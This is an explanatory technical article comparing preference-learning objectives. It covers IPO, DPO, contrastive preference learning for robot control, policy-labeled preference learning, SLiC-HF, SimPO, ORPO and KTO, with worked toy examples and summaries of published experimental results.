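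When the share of labels favoring a response rises from 99% to 100%, IPO's policy barely changes, but at β = 10 the probability DPO gives that response rises from 0.61 to 1. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove more generally that as β grows, IPO's optimum approaches the reference policy even when every label is 0 or 1, while DPO's does not. As β shrinks toward zero, both methods put all the probability on the single best response.

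### Log-ratio margins add up

Each margin is a difference between two values of log(π/πref), so the margin of a over c always equals the margin of a over b plus the margin of b over c. IPO's targets therefore conflict when comparisons share responses.

Azar and colleagues' first toy dataset, with one choice each of a over b, b over c and a over c, is an example. The third margin is the sum of the first two, so if those both reached their target of 1/(2β), the third would be twice its target. The least-squares compromise sets the first two to 1/(3β) and the third to 2/(3β). These equal the differences between the win rates of 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6, divided by β. With a uniform reference, the resulting probabilities of a, b and c are 45%, 32% and 23% at β = 1. At β = 10 each is within about one percentage point of a third, and at β = 0.1 the policy produces a 96% of the time. The β = 10 result agrees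 with the earlier experiment, where a high β kept IPO near the reference.

The same three responses can also form a cycle, with a beating b, b beating c and c beating a. Azar and colleagues list this dataset but did not train on it. Around the cycle, the three margins sum to zero whatever the policy. Writing t for the target 1/(2β), the total IPO loss is

(sum of h²) − 2t · (sum of h) + 3t²

The middle term is zero, so the loss is lowest when all three margins are zero and the policy equals the reference. DPO also returns the reference policy, by the same symmetry as in the earlier 70% cycle, even though each pair here has only one recorded winner. One-sided labels therefore don't always make DPO diverge.

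*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) lists the ability to model non-transitive preferences as an advantage of IPO. IPO accepts such preferences as input, since its derivation doesn't require the preferences to form a ranking. But a policy's log-ratio margins cannot form a cycle, and training on a symmetric cycle of preferences produces the same policy as if there had been no preferences.

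### Where the scalar is

Azar and colleagues themselves say that the standard way to optimize IPO's objective would be RLHF with the win rate against μ as the reward. Their loss avoids estimating that reward and running reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues also introduce IPO as the RLHF objective with "an alternative reward function", and *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) repeats this description.

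Other papers emphasize what IPO leaves out. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes IPO as optimizing preference probabilities "rather than a proxy reward". Yet its formula for the optimal policy has the win rate exactly where RLHF's formula has the reward. (An online version of IPO lets the opponent change during training, so its win rates change too.)

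IPO is reward-free in three of the four senses. It needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning, and it doesn't assume that a scalar explains people's choices. It is not reward-free in the fourth sense, because training fits a scalar, β log(π/πref), to the comparisons, and the policy is optimal for that scalar under the usual KL penalty. At the optimum, the scalar equals each response's win rate minus a constant for the prompt. Unlike DPO's implicit reward, the win rate always lies between 0 and 1.

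Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that a win rate is also the right thing to measure. They set two conditions for scoring a model from preference data alone. If the model and its opponent each give one fixed response, the score must rise with the probability that people prefer the model's response. If a model, an opponent or a set of prompts is a mixture, the score must be the weighted average of the scores for its parts. Only a win rate satisfies both conditions, but their definition allows any strictly increasing function to be applied to each preference probability before averaging. That function can be the log-odds as well as the identity, which IPO uses, so the argument supports the general objective without favoring IPO's version.

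### A Bradley–Terry fit also ranks by win rate

DPO never mentions win rates, yet under balanced comparisons it ranks responses by them. "Balanced" here means that both responses in each pair are independent draws from μ. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss, a small change in r(y) has no effect on the loss. This requires that

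win rate of y = average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over z drawn from μ

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so one response has a higher fitted reward than another exactly when it has a higher win rate. The proof assumes only that the loss has a finite minimum and that each response can have its own reward, so it holds even if preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model.

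The identity in the proof is old, and Halpern and colleagues trace it through Bradley and Terry's paper back to Zermelo. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) contains another version of the theorem for RLHF. Voting theorists call this way of ranking the Borda rule. It favors responses that do fairly well against everything over ones that some people love and others reject. Critics say this can make the winners bland.

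DPO and RLHF share the optimal policy for the fitted reward, so the ratio π/πref ranks responses in the same order as that reward. When comparisons are balanced, this is also the order of their win rates. IPO's optimum ranks responses by win rate too. In this case, the exact DPO and IPO solutions can change a response's probability by different amounts, but they give the largest proportional increase to the same response.

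### Two toy results that don't fit

One of Azar and colleagues' experiments appears to contradict this. They tested both methods on four responses with the preferences below. Each entry is the share of people who prefer the row's response to the column's. The last two columns give each response's win rate, counting a response against itself as a tie, and its best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward, both calculated for a uniform μ.

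| Response | vs. 1 | vs. 2 | vs. 3 | vs. 4 | Win rate | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99% | 25% | 25% | 0.4975 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 1% | 50% | 75% | 25% | 0.3775 | −0.54 |
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.4375 | −0.28 |
| 4 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% | 0.6875 | 0.83 |

They report that at β = 0.1 with a uniform reference, IPO favors response 4 and DPO favors response 1. They attribute DPO's choice to the skewing effect of response 1's 99% win over response 2. The calculation for IPO agrees, giving response 4 about 78% of the probability. But response 4 also has by far the highest fitted reward, and at this β DPO's optimum should produce it more than 99.9% of the time. Averaging the log-odds directly, as in the general objective, also puts response 4 first, at 0.82 against 0.60 for response 1.

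A different μ would not explain the disagreement, because it would change the order for both methods together. Unbalanced pairs might explain it. If the data contained the pair of responses 1 and 2 about 22 times as often as each of the other pairs, responses 1 and 4 would tie in DPO's fit, and at higher ratios response 1 would rank above response 4. Training that stopped short of the optimum could also explain the disagreement. The preferences in the table alone do not make DPO choose response 1.

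The third toy dataset has a different problem. As printed, it contains one choice of a over b and one of b over a, and c appears in neither. Both losses then depend only on the margin between a and b and are lowest when it is zero, so the reference policy, where training starts, already minimizes both. Yet according to the paper, DPO ignored the reference at every β, while IPO lowered the probability of c gradually as β changed.

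The printed dataset probably omits a choice of b over c. With that choice included, a and c would still never be compared directly, as the text says. DPO would drive the probability of c to zero, and IPO would give c a probability of about 32%, 23% and 0.3% at β = 10, 1 and 0.1, which matches the reported behavior.

Taken as printed, the dataset illustrates an objection by Jiang, Huang and Wei (2023) in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*. They point out that the IPO loss, like DPO's, controls only the ratios between responses that people compared, so it does nothing to keep c near its reference probability. They therefore add a term that trains the policy to keep producing the data behind the reference model.

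### Changing what gets compared

A response's win rate depends on which responses it is compared with. In the table, response 4 beats each of the others 75% of the time. Suppose the pool contains five versions of response 2 instead of one, and people treat them as identical. Response 1 almost always beats response 2, so its win rate rises to 0.744, ahead of response 4 at 0.719, although nobody's preferences have changed. IPO and DPO would now favor response 1. Halpern and colleagues consider this a realistic risk because language models often produce many versions of the same answer.

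*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that when one response beats every other, some choice of μ makes IPO rank it first, but no single μ does so for all such preferences. For some consistently ordered preferences, changing μ can move the best response to any position except last.

Changing μ cannot reverse the order of the responses if preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that when A is preferred to B and B to C, A is preferred to C at least as strongly as in either of those comparisons. Bradley–Terry preferences satisfy this condition, but IPO's scores still depend on μ. Take three responses with Bradley–Terry rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Under a uniform μ, neighboring win rates differ by 0.204. If μ instead produces the best response 80% of the time and the others 10% each, the best response's win rate is 0.223 above the middle one's, which is 0.166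 above the worst one's. DPO's fitted rewards would be one unit apart in both cases.

These effects can build up when a developer repeatedly trains a policy and uses it to generate the next set of comparisons. Chen, He and colleagues prove that if preferences are strictly ordered in this strong sense and each new policy becomes the next reference, repeated IPO eventually produces only the top response. If the preferences contain a cycle, the policy can oscillate. They saw both patterns when they simulated the updates on preferences constructed from a dataset of human ratings, and they reach similar conclusions about DPO.

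The ranking also depends on how developers record disagreement. Halpern and colleagues note that many projects reduce several votes to a single majority label before training. The fit then ranks responses by how many opponents they beat, which is the Copeland rule. In the table, responses 1, 2 and 3 each beat one other response by majority, so they would tie, although their ordinary win rates differ. Response 4 would win every comparison, so DPO's reward for it would diverge while IPO's would stay finite.

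### Same order, different scale

For balanced comparisons with a finite Bradley–Terry fit, the difference between DPO and IPO is one of scale. When preferences are close to even, the logistic function is nearly a straight line with slope 1/4, so differences in win rate are about a quarter of differences in fitted reward. IPO with β = 0.025 then gives nearly the same policy as DPO with β = 0.1. Comparing the two methods at the same β therefore makes IPO look more conservative than it needs to be.

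No single adjustment of β works for strong preferences, because log-odds grow without limit while two win rates can differ by at most 1. IPO's optimum can therefore change the odds between any two responses by a factor of at most exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and 22,000 at β = 0.1.

The difference in scale can also change which response the policy produces more often, because that depends on πref as well as the score. In the earlier example, the reference produced w 10% of the time, and 70% of people preferred it. With β = 0.1, DPO raised the probability of w to 99.8%. If the data contains w and l equally often, IPO raises it to only 45%, so l remains more likely. Chen, Malladi and colleagues point out that, with single labels, IPO's optimum ranks w above l only if 1/(2β) exceeds the reference's log-odds in favor of l. Yang and colleagues measured a spread of 47 for Llama 3, and for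 a pair with log-odds that large, β would have to be below about 0.011.

Real datasets can also lack the overlapping comparisons that turn individual choices into win rates. If each response appears in only one pair and the model can fit every label, all the margins reach 1/(2β), and the score shows which response was preferred but not how strongly. Rho (2025) interprets IPO this way in *Margin Adaptive DPO*. The implicit reward difference is 1/2 for every pair, which would mean a 62% preference under the Bradley–Terry model, so IPO exaggerates weaker preferences and understates stronger ones. Any information about preference strength has to come from how the network generalizes across pairs.

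### Tests on language models

Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems and left language models to later work, which has had mixed results. In Cho and colleagues' comparison on Reddit data, described earlier, IPO was well ahead of DPO on LLaMA 7B but not on Pythia 2.8B. The same models show a similar pattern on AlpacaFarm prompts, which were not in the training data. The table again gives length-adjusted win rates against the model before preference training.

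| Method | Pythia 2.8B | LLaMA 7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 56% | 24% |
| IPO | 56% | 49% |
| IPO with vote-based targets | 56% | 50% |

An unchanged model would score 50%, so IPO's advantage on LLaMA came from avoiding the damage that DPO did, and training brought no measurable improvement. Vote-based targets helped more on prompts from the Reddit data, where they raised IPO's score from 43% to 48% on LLaMA and from 50% to 53% on Pythia.

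IPO keeps margins finite, but methods that use an explicit reward model have still outperformed it on summarization. On Fisch and colleagues' skewed summaries, IPO did worse than distillation from such a model. Rho used a reward model to weight each pair separately and reports that this produced better summaries from a 7-billion-parameter model than DPO or IPO did. The next-best method in that test was a DPO variant that adjusts β for each batch.

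Zhang and Ranganath compared the objectives themselves by training Pythia 2.8B with PPO to maximize the average of either the preference probability (the identity) or its log-odds, using two datasets and four values of β. The preference probabilities came from three sources: a learned model that reads both responses together, a Bradley–Terry reward model, and the "oracle" judge that labeled the data and scored the results. Neither objective was systematically better. The identity produced a higher win rate than log-odds in 14 of 24 settings.

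The identity's record varied with the source of the preference probabilities, from seven wins in eight settings with the oracle judge to five with the learned model and two with the Bradley–Terry reward model. A bounded reward may be easier for PPO to optimize when the preference probabilities are accurate, but Zhang and Ranganath did not test this explanation. How far each run reduced its own training loss predicted the win rate much better than the choice of function did.

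The same paper notes that the IPO and DPO losses both measure the policy only on a fixed set of pairs, so a lower loss doesn't guarantee a higher win rate. This holds for IPO even though the exact optimum of its loss maximizes the win rate minus the KL penalty. Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing checkpoints by measuring the win rate directly.

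## Contrastive preference learning for sequences of actions

DPO and IPO treat a response as a single choice that people judge as a whole. A robot arm opening a drawer makes many choices in a row, and each one changes the situation in which it makes the next. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for such problems, known as CPL. Like DPO, CPL trains a policy directly on comparisons, but it doesn't need both options to start from the same situation.

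### Value, advantage and regret

At each step, the policy observes a state s, takes an action a with probability π(a | s), receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state. It aims for a high total reward, in which a discount factor γ may give later steps less weight. The value V*(s) is the expected total from state s onward under the best policy. Q*(s, a) is the expected total if the policy takes action a first and acts optimally afterwards. The optimal advantage is the difference:

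A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the optimal advantage is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one, so it measures how much an action loses compared with acting optimally. Regret is the same quantity with the sign reversed.

People compare segments, which are short stretches of behavior. CPL assumes that they tend to prefer the segment with less regret, and that the log-odds of preferring one segment to another equal the difference between their summed advantages. The more common assumption uses partial return, the sum of the rewards within each segment. If only reaching a goal earns a reward, two segments that stop short of it have the same partial return, but their regrets differ if one moves toward the goal and the other away from it.

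### From advantages to a policy

CPL relies on maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards the policy for keeping its actions random. The objective is the expected sum of r(s, a) − β log π(a | s) over all steps. Suppose we already know Q* for every action in some state. The policy should then maximize the average of Q* − β log π in that state. This is the RLHF objective with Q* as the reward and a uniform reference policy, apart from a constant, so the solution has the same form:

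π*(a | s) = exp(Q*(s, a)/β) / [sum over all actions b of exp(Q*(s, b)/β)]

The highest average the policy can reach is β times the logarithm of the denominator, and this is V*(s). Taking logarithms of both sides gives

β log π*(a | s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s) = A*(s, a)

In DPO, the normalizing term cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. Two robot segments usually pass through different states, so the values of those states would not cancel. The assumption about regret solves this problem because each advantage already has V* subtracted.

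The preference model now depends on the policy alone. Let S be the sum of γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) over the steps of a segment. The CPL loss is

average over the dataset of −log σ(β[S(preferred) − S(rejected)])

Theorem 1 of the paper states that, with unlimited comparisons that follow the regret model, CPL recovers the optimal policy for the reward they are based on. Matching every preference probability determines the summed advantages of all segments up to one shared constant, and the requirement that the action probabilities in each state sum to 1 determines that constant.

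### A two-step example

A robot arm can first approach a cup or retreat from it. It can then grasp or wait if it is near the cup, or wait or turn if it is far away. Grasping earns a reward of 2 and every other action earns 0. With β and γ both 1, working backward from the second step gives values of log(e² + 1) = 2.13 near the cup, log 2 = 0.69 far from it and 2.34 at the start.

| State | Action | Reward | Advantage | Best policy |
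|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | approach | 0 | −0.21 | 0.81 |
| start | retreat | 0 | −1.65 | 0.19 |
| near | grasp | 2 | −0.13 | 0.88 |
| near | wait | 0 | −2.13 | 0.12 |
| far | wait | 0 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| far | turn | 0 | −0.69 | 0.50 |

If people see only the first move, the regret model predicts that they prefer approaching 81% of the time. The partial return model predicts 50%, since neither move earns any reward yet. For complete runs from the start, the two models agree. The summed advantage is −0.34 for approaching and grasping and −2.34 for approaching and waiting. The difference of 2 equals the difference in reward, so both models predict that people prefer the run with grasping 88% of the time.

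Far from the cup, both actions have an advantage of −0.69 even though neither is a mistake, because the value includes the bonus for randomness, which no single action receives. With 100 equally good actions, each would have an advantage of −4.6. The "regret" in CPL therefore doesn't measure only error, though a smaller β reduces the discrepancy.

### Relation to DPO and contrastive learning

Hejna and colleagues derive DPO as the special case in which each segment is a single action from the same state. Replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty changes the advantage to β log(π/πref), and the loss becomes a multi-step version of DPO. If the actions are tokens, the segments are complete responses to one prompt, and γ is 1, then the tokens' log-ratios add up to the response's log-ratio and the loss is exactly DPO's. The two losses can differ in multi-turn conversations, where the user's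 replies also change the state. Hejna and colleagues suggested applying their method to such conversations, but in 2023 they knew of no dataset with multi-turn preferences.

The method's name comes from contrastive learning, which trains a model to score a positive example above negative ones. The CPL loss is a form of noise-contrastive estimation in which a segment's score is its discounted sum of log-probabilities. When people rank several segments, the loss becomes a sum of the InfoNCE losses common in representation learning, with the lower-ranked segments as the negatives.

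### Probability on actions nobody compared

Like DPO's loss, the CPL loss doesn't determine how much probability goes to options that nobody compared, because it is convex in log π but not strictly convex. In Hejna and colleagues' example, people compare only the first two of three actions and choose each equally often, so probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give the same loss as 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. This is especially dangerous for a robot, because an unfamiliar action can lead to a state that appears nowhere in the data, where the policy has nothing to guide its next action. If all the comparisons in the example favor the first action, the second action's advantage goes to minus infinity, as the implicit reward does in DPO.

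To keep the policy close to the data, Hejna and colleagues multiply S(rejected) by a number λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the loss in the example is 0.88 for the first policy and 1.43 for the second, so training now favors the actions that people compared. However, the modified loss is not the likelihood of the regret model, and Theorem 1 doesn't cover it. The main experiments use this modified loss.

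### Tests on robot manipulation

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six simulated tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark: picking an object from a bin, pressing a button, opening a door, opening a drawer, sliding a plate and sweeping an object into a hole. For each task, they trained a policy until it succeeded about half the time, recorded 2,500 attempts and cut 64-step segments from them. They labeled the comparisons between segments using estimates of regret from a second policy, trained to succeed every time. The "dense" datasets compared every pair among 2,500 segments, while the "sparse" ones had 20,000 segments but only 10,000 comparisons.

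They compared CPL with several other methods:

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** imitates all the segments and then only the preferred ones.
- **P-IQL** fits a reward model that assumes partial return, then runs offline reinforcement learning on it.
- **PPO** also collected 3.84 million additional steps in the simulator, which gave it 25 times as much data as CPL had in the dense setting.

When the policy received the robot's state, CPL beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks with sparse comparisons and did even better with dense ones. PPO did not consistently beat CPL, despite having extra data. When the policy received camera images instead, CPL beat P-IQL on four tasks and tied on one with dense comparisons. With sparse comparisons, the two performed about equally on most tasks.

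CPL also took less time to train from images than P-IQL, 10.2 hours against 16.5. It had 2.1 million parameters against P-IQL's 9.6 million, because P-IQL also trains a reward function and two value functions. The labels follow the regret model that CPL assumes, so these results concern how well CPL learns when that assumption holds.

A smaller test used 100 or 500 real human preferences about simulated walking and hopping. Higher scores are better. Preference Transformer is another method that trains a reward model.

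| Data | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium and expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

Hejna and colleagues suspect that CPL did badly on the Walker replay data because one person had labeled it using rules planned in advance. Because they had few labels, they first trained a separate model to predict people's choices and used it to label many more pairs. They argue that this model isn't a reward function because it evaluates whole segments, not single actions. But reward models for language models also evaluate whole responses, so this version of CPL still relies on what amounts to a separate reward model.

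### Where the reward is

In its standard form, CPL needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) trains robots with CPL on labels from an AI model. Its title accurately describes the method as working without reward modeling, but doesn't mention reinforcement learning. CPL still assumes a scalar reward, because the regret in its preference model is defined in terms of an expert's hidden reward function.

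CPL training also fits a scalar, β log π(a | s), that the policy maximizes. Hejna and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that the advantage CPL learns is always the optimal advantage for some reward. As with DPO's implicit reward, this holds for any policy, so it isn't evidence that CPL has found the expert's reward.

Even a perfect CPL policy would not reveal that reward. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, prove that a policy π is optimal for exactly those rewards that have the form

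r(s, a) = β log π(a | s) + f(s) − γ · (average of f over the next state)

where f can be any function of the state. Setting f to zero everywhere gives the advantage, while setting it to V* gives the expert's reward. In the cup example, the first choice penalizes every action a little or a lot, and the second pays 2 for a grasp. Both lead to the same policy. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, point out that f drops out when there is only one step, as in DPO, but not when there are several.

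The difference matters if the environment changes. Suppose someone moves the cup behind the arm, so that the retreating action now brings the arm near the cup and the approaching action takes it away. If a developer plans again with the original reward, the arm retreats 81% of the time. With the advantage as the reward, every state has a value of zero, so where an action leads no longer affects the plan. The arm still takes the approaching action 81% of the time, which now moves it away from the cup.

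### When developers mistake an advantage for a reward

If people's choices follow regret, a standard reward model trained on segments also learns an advantage. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when developers then use that advantage as the reward in reinforcement learning.

Using the exact advantage as the reward gives an optimal policy. The best action in every state has a reward of zero and all others have less, so choosing the best immediate reward is also best in the long run. The set of optimal policies doesn't change, and the discount factor no longer matters. The immediate reward contains the information the policy needs, and in their tests a standard algorithm learned faster from a learned advantage than from the true reward. Reinforcement learning is still wasteful here, because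 the developer could simply pick the action with the highest advantage. Hejna and colleagues expected P-IQL to benefit from such a reward in their experiments. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) also notes that maximizing the advantage gives an equivalent optimal policy.

Errors in the learned advantage can do more damage. Adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change the preference between two segments of equal length, so the preference data can't determine the constant. If it is too high, the agent can collect reward forever by looping instead of finishing its task. If every loop loses reward, the agent will try to finish even when it should keep going.

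Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds. Using the learned advantage as a reward gave a different result from acting on it directly in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the total reward around the best loop correctly predicted which approach would do better. Adding segments that continue after the task has ended, with no further reward, moved the highest advantage in each state closer to zero, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

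CPL avoids the arbitrary constant because its action probabilities must sum to 1. The problem can return if a developer uses β log π as a reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, without the entropy bonus. With a finite set of actions, every action with a probability below 1 would then have a negative reward, which would push the agent to finish early.

The opposite mistake, using CPL when people judge by partial return, can be worse. If people compare only the first moves in the cup example this way, they choose each move half the time, and CPL learns to approach half the time instead of 81%. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) train a CPL-style loss on synthetic preferences based on total reward. They justify this by saying that their tasks have dense rewards, which give the agent feedback throughout, but segments can still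 differ in the states they start from and lead to.

Knox and colleagues apply the same idea to chatbots. Developers commonly train a chatbot to maximize the score of each reply, as if the conversation ended there. That is hard to justify if the score is a reward, since a reply's benefits may come several turns later. If the score is an advantage, it already includes those later effects, so choosing the reply with the highest score is correct, with no change to the code.

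### Accounting for who produced the data

The optimal advantage assumes that every later action is optimal. Cho, Ju and colleagues object that real data comes from imperfect policies. Suppose the operator of the robot arm always waits after the first move. Approaching the cup then achieves no more than retreating, and people who judge the moves by what this operator achieves will be evenly split. CPL would then rate the two moves as equally good.

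Their method, policy-labeled preference learning (PPL), records which policy produced each segment and replaces the advantage with

β · [log π(a | s) − D]

where D is the expected discounted sum of KL divergences between the recorded policy and π in later states. In the example, D is 2.13 after approaching and 0.69 after retreating. Subtracting these from −0.21 and −1.65 gives −2.34 for both moves, so PPL can explain the even split without changing the best policy. If nobody knows which policy produced a segment, PPL treats each recorded action as one that the policy was certain to take.

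Cho, Ju and colleagues tested PPL on the same six MetaWorld tasks. The table shows success rates averaged over the tasks. "One policy" means all the data came from a policy with about 50% success, and "mixed" adds data from a second policy with 20% success.

| Data | SFT | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy, dense | 58% | 63% | 51% | 68% |
| One policy, sparse | 55% | 69% | 51% | 72% |
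| Mixed, dense | 43% | 52% | 34% | 57% |
| Mixed, sparse | 44% | 58% | 40% | 66% |

P-IQL beat CPL in 23 of the 24 task-dataset combinations, which contradicts the original results. Even SFT, which only imitates preferred segments, beat it in 21. Cho, Ju and colleagues used a simpler procedure to estimate regret and warn that their labels may be noisier, though every method received the same labels. CPL's lead over a method with an explicit reward model therefore seems to depend heavily on label quality. PPL beat CPL in 22 combinations but beat P-IQL in only 14, so its advantage over reward modeling is less consistent than its advantage over CPL.

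Kim and colleagues adapted PPL to language models by adding a reference policy. They trained Qwen3-4B on answers from four other models, so the data again came from several policies. With PPL, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 55%, compared with 33% with DPO and 36% with IPO. But the model did better with KTO than with PPL on all five mathematics tests. KTO learns from individual answers marked good or bad and does not use regret.

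## Losses that drop the reference model or the implicit reward

DPO and IPO score a response by how much more probable it is under the policy than under the reference. SLiC-HF, SimPO and ORPO compute their scores from the policy alone, so they need no reference model. KTO keeps DPO's score but learns from individual responses labeled good or bad. Explicit preference optimization (EXPO) is claimed to need no implicit reward.

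### SLiC-HF

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, adapted an earlier method, sequence likelihood calibration, to human preferences. The loss for one comparison is

max(0, δ − [log π(w | x) − log π(l | x)]) − λ log π(y₀ | x)

where y₀ is a text for the model to imitate, such as a human-written summary. The first term widens the gap between the two log-probabilities until it reaches δ, and then stops. Zhao and colleagues set δ to 1, so w needs to be only about 2.7 times as probable as l, even if every rater prefers it. The second term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. It replaces the KL penalty and keeps the policy near its starting point without a second copy of the model.

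SLiC-HF scores a response by log π(y | x). This score is still the reward of a regularized objective, but one without a reference policy. As in CPL, replacing the KL penalty with a bonus of β times the policy's entropy makes the reward equal to β log π(y | x) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Every policy is therefore optimal under this bonus when the reward is β times its own log-probabilities.

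The direct version of SLiC-HF trains on human comparisons without a reward model. But its summaries kept getting longer during training, and Zhao and colleagues used a separately trained ranking model to choose the checkpoint. In the other version, the starting model writes eight summaries of each post, and an 11-billion-parameter model picks winners and losers among them. The researchers tried both a reward model, which scores one summary at a time, and a ranking model, which reads two and picks one. The ranking model agreed with 73% of held-out human choices and the reward model with 71%. The ranking model gives no number to an individual summary, but the policy trained on its choices still assigns one to each summary.

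A 770-million-parameter policy trained on the ranking model's labels beat a 6-billion-parameter PPO model in 66% of human comparisons. When trained on the reward model's labels, it won 56%, which was not a significant lead.

### SimPO

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, divide the log-probability by the number of tokens, |y|, and subtract a target margin γ:

−log σ[(β/|w|) log π(w | x) − (β/|l|) log π(l | x) − γ]

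The SimPO paper recommends a β of 2 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5. SLiC-HF's ranking loss stops falling once the gap between the responses reaches δ. If one response always wins, SimPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows past γ, and *Explicit Preference Optimization* warns that training SimPO to convergence is "never feasible".

Meng and colleagues wanted a score closer to what the model uses when it generates text, because generation doesn't involve the reference model. They found that in almost half of the UltraFeedback training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ordered correctly, the preferred response had the lower average log-probability. The example below shows how this can happen with a short and a long response.

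| | Short response | Long response | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 20 | 100 | |
| log π | −20 | −60 | |
| log πref | −24 | −62 | |
| DPO score, β = 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | short |
| SimPO score, β = 2 | −2.0 | −1.2 | long |

DPO favors the short response because training raised its probability more. SimPO favors the long one because its tokens are more predictable, with an average probability (a geometric mean) of 55% against 37%. But the policy is exp(40) times as likely to write the complete short response as the complete long one, so SimPO's ranking doesn't match how often ordinary sampling produces each text. Beam search, however, does rank candidate texts by average log-probability.

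Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derive a simpler form of SimPO's loss from the entropy-regularized objective, using the same steps that lead to DPO. The derivation doesn't produce length normalization or the margin, which Çağatan and Akgün describe as practical additions. These additions account for much of SimPO's performance. On AlpacaEval 2, a Mistral base model reached a length-adjusted win rate of 21.5% with SimPO and 15.1% with DPO. SimPO's win rate fell to 16.8% without the margin and to 11.9% without length normalization.

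Length normalization also changes the objective for which the score is a reward. If the entropy bonus is divided by length, the policy maximizes the average of r − (β/|y|) log π, and the solution satisfies r = (β/|y|)(log π + 1) plus a constant. Apart from the constant, this reward exceeds SimPO's score by β/|y|, which is 0.1 for the short response above and 0.02 for the long one. SimPO's score is therefore nearly the reward for this objective, which still has no penalty for moving away from the reference model.

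Çağatan and Akgün optimized this objective directly, using an explicit reward model and reinforcement learning to train Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. At 2.8 billion parameters, no run beat the starting model, whereas a KL penalty kept training stable at a learning rate at least ten times as high. They explain that the KL penalty pulls the policy back when it drifts, but the entropy bonus grows as a text becomes less probable. They ran each setting only once. SimPO trains on fixed pairs and usually avoids this failure. Meng and colleagues credit small learning rates and varied data, but acknowledge that a SimPO policy could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate.

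### ORPO

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, combine preference training with supervised fine-tuning. They had found that fine-tuning a small model on preferred responses also made the rejected ones more probable, so they added a term to separate the two:

−log π(w | x) − λ log σ(log[p(w)/(1 − p(w))] − log[p(l)/(1 − p(l))])

Here p(y) is exp[(1/|y|) log π(y | x)], the geometric mean of the token probabilities. As *RainbowPO* (2024) points out, this makes ORPO another length-normalized method.

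ORPO's score is the log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)]. Hong and colleagues interpret p/(1 − p) as the odds that the model generates the response, but that interpretation is correct only for one-token responses. For the short response above, p is 0.37, but the model would generate the whole response only about twice in a billion attempts. The score is −0.54 for the short response and 0.20 for the long one. Log-odds rise with average log-probability, so ORPO always ranks two responses in the same order as SimPO. Its score is not the reward of a KL-penalized objective, and Hong and colleagues don't derive it from one.

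### KTO

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, start from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Let r be log(π/πref), and let the reference point z₀ be KL(π ‖ πref), which is the average of r over the policy's own responses. The loss is

- λ_D · [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))] for a good response
- λ_U · [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))] for a bad one

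The two weights, λ_D and λ_U, can correct for an imbalance between good and bad examples. Sampling enough responses to compute z₀ would be slow, so KTO estimates it by pairing responses with the wrong prompts and uses each estimate for several examples.

βr is DPO's implicit reward, so it is still the reward of a KL-penalized objective. But KTO depends on the level of this reward as well as on differences between responses. Adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to one prompt can move some rewards from below z₀ to above it. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.2 that, with z₀ held fixed, two rewards can predict the same comparisons and have the same optimal policy but give different KTO values.

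KTO also handles disagreement differently. Suppose a share q of raters label a response good and both weights are 1. With u = β(r − z₀), the average loss is q + (1 − 2q)σ(u). If q is above one half, the loss always falls as u rises, so even with a 70% majority, training pushes the score up without limit. The gradient shrinks when the score is far from z₀ in either direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that KTO therefore ignores many mislabeled examples, though they concede it may also ignore examples that are hard but important.

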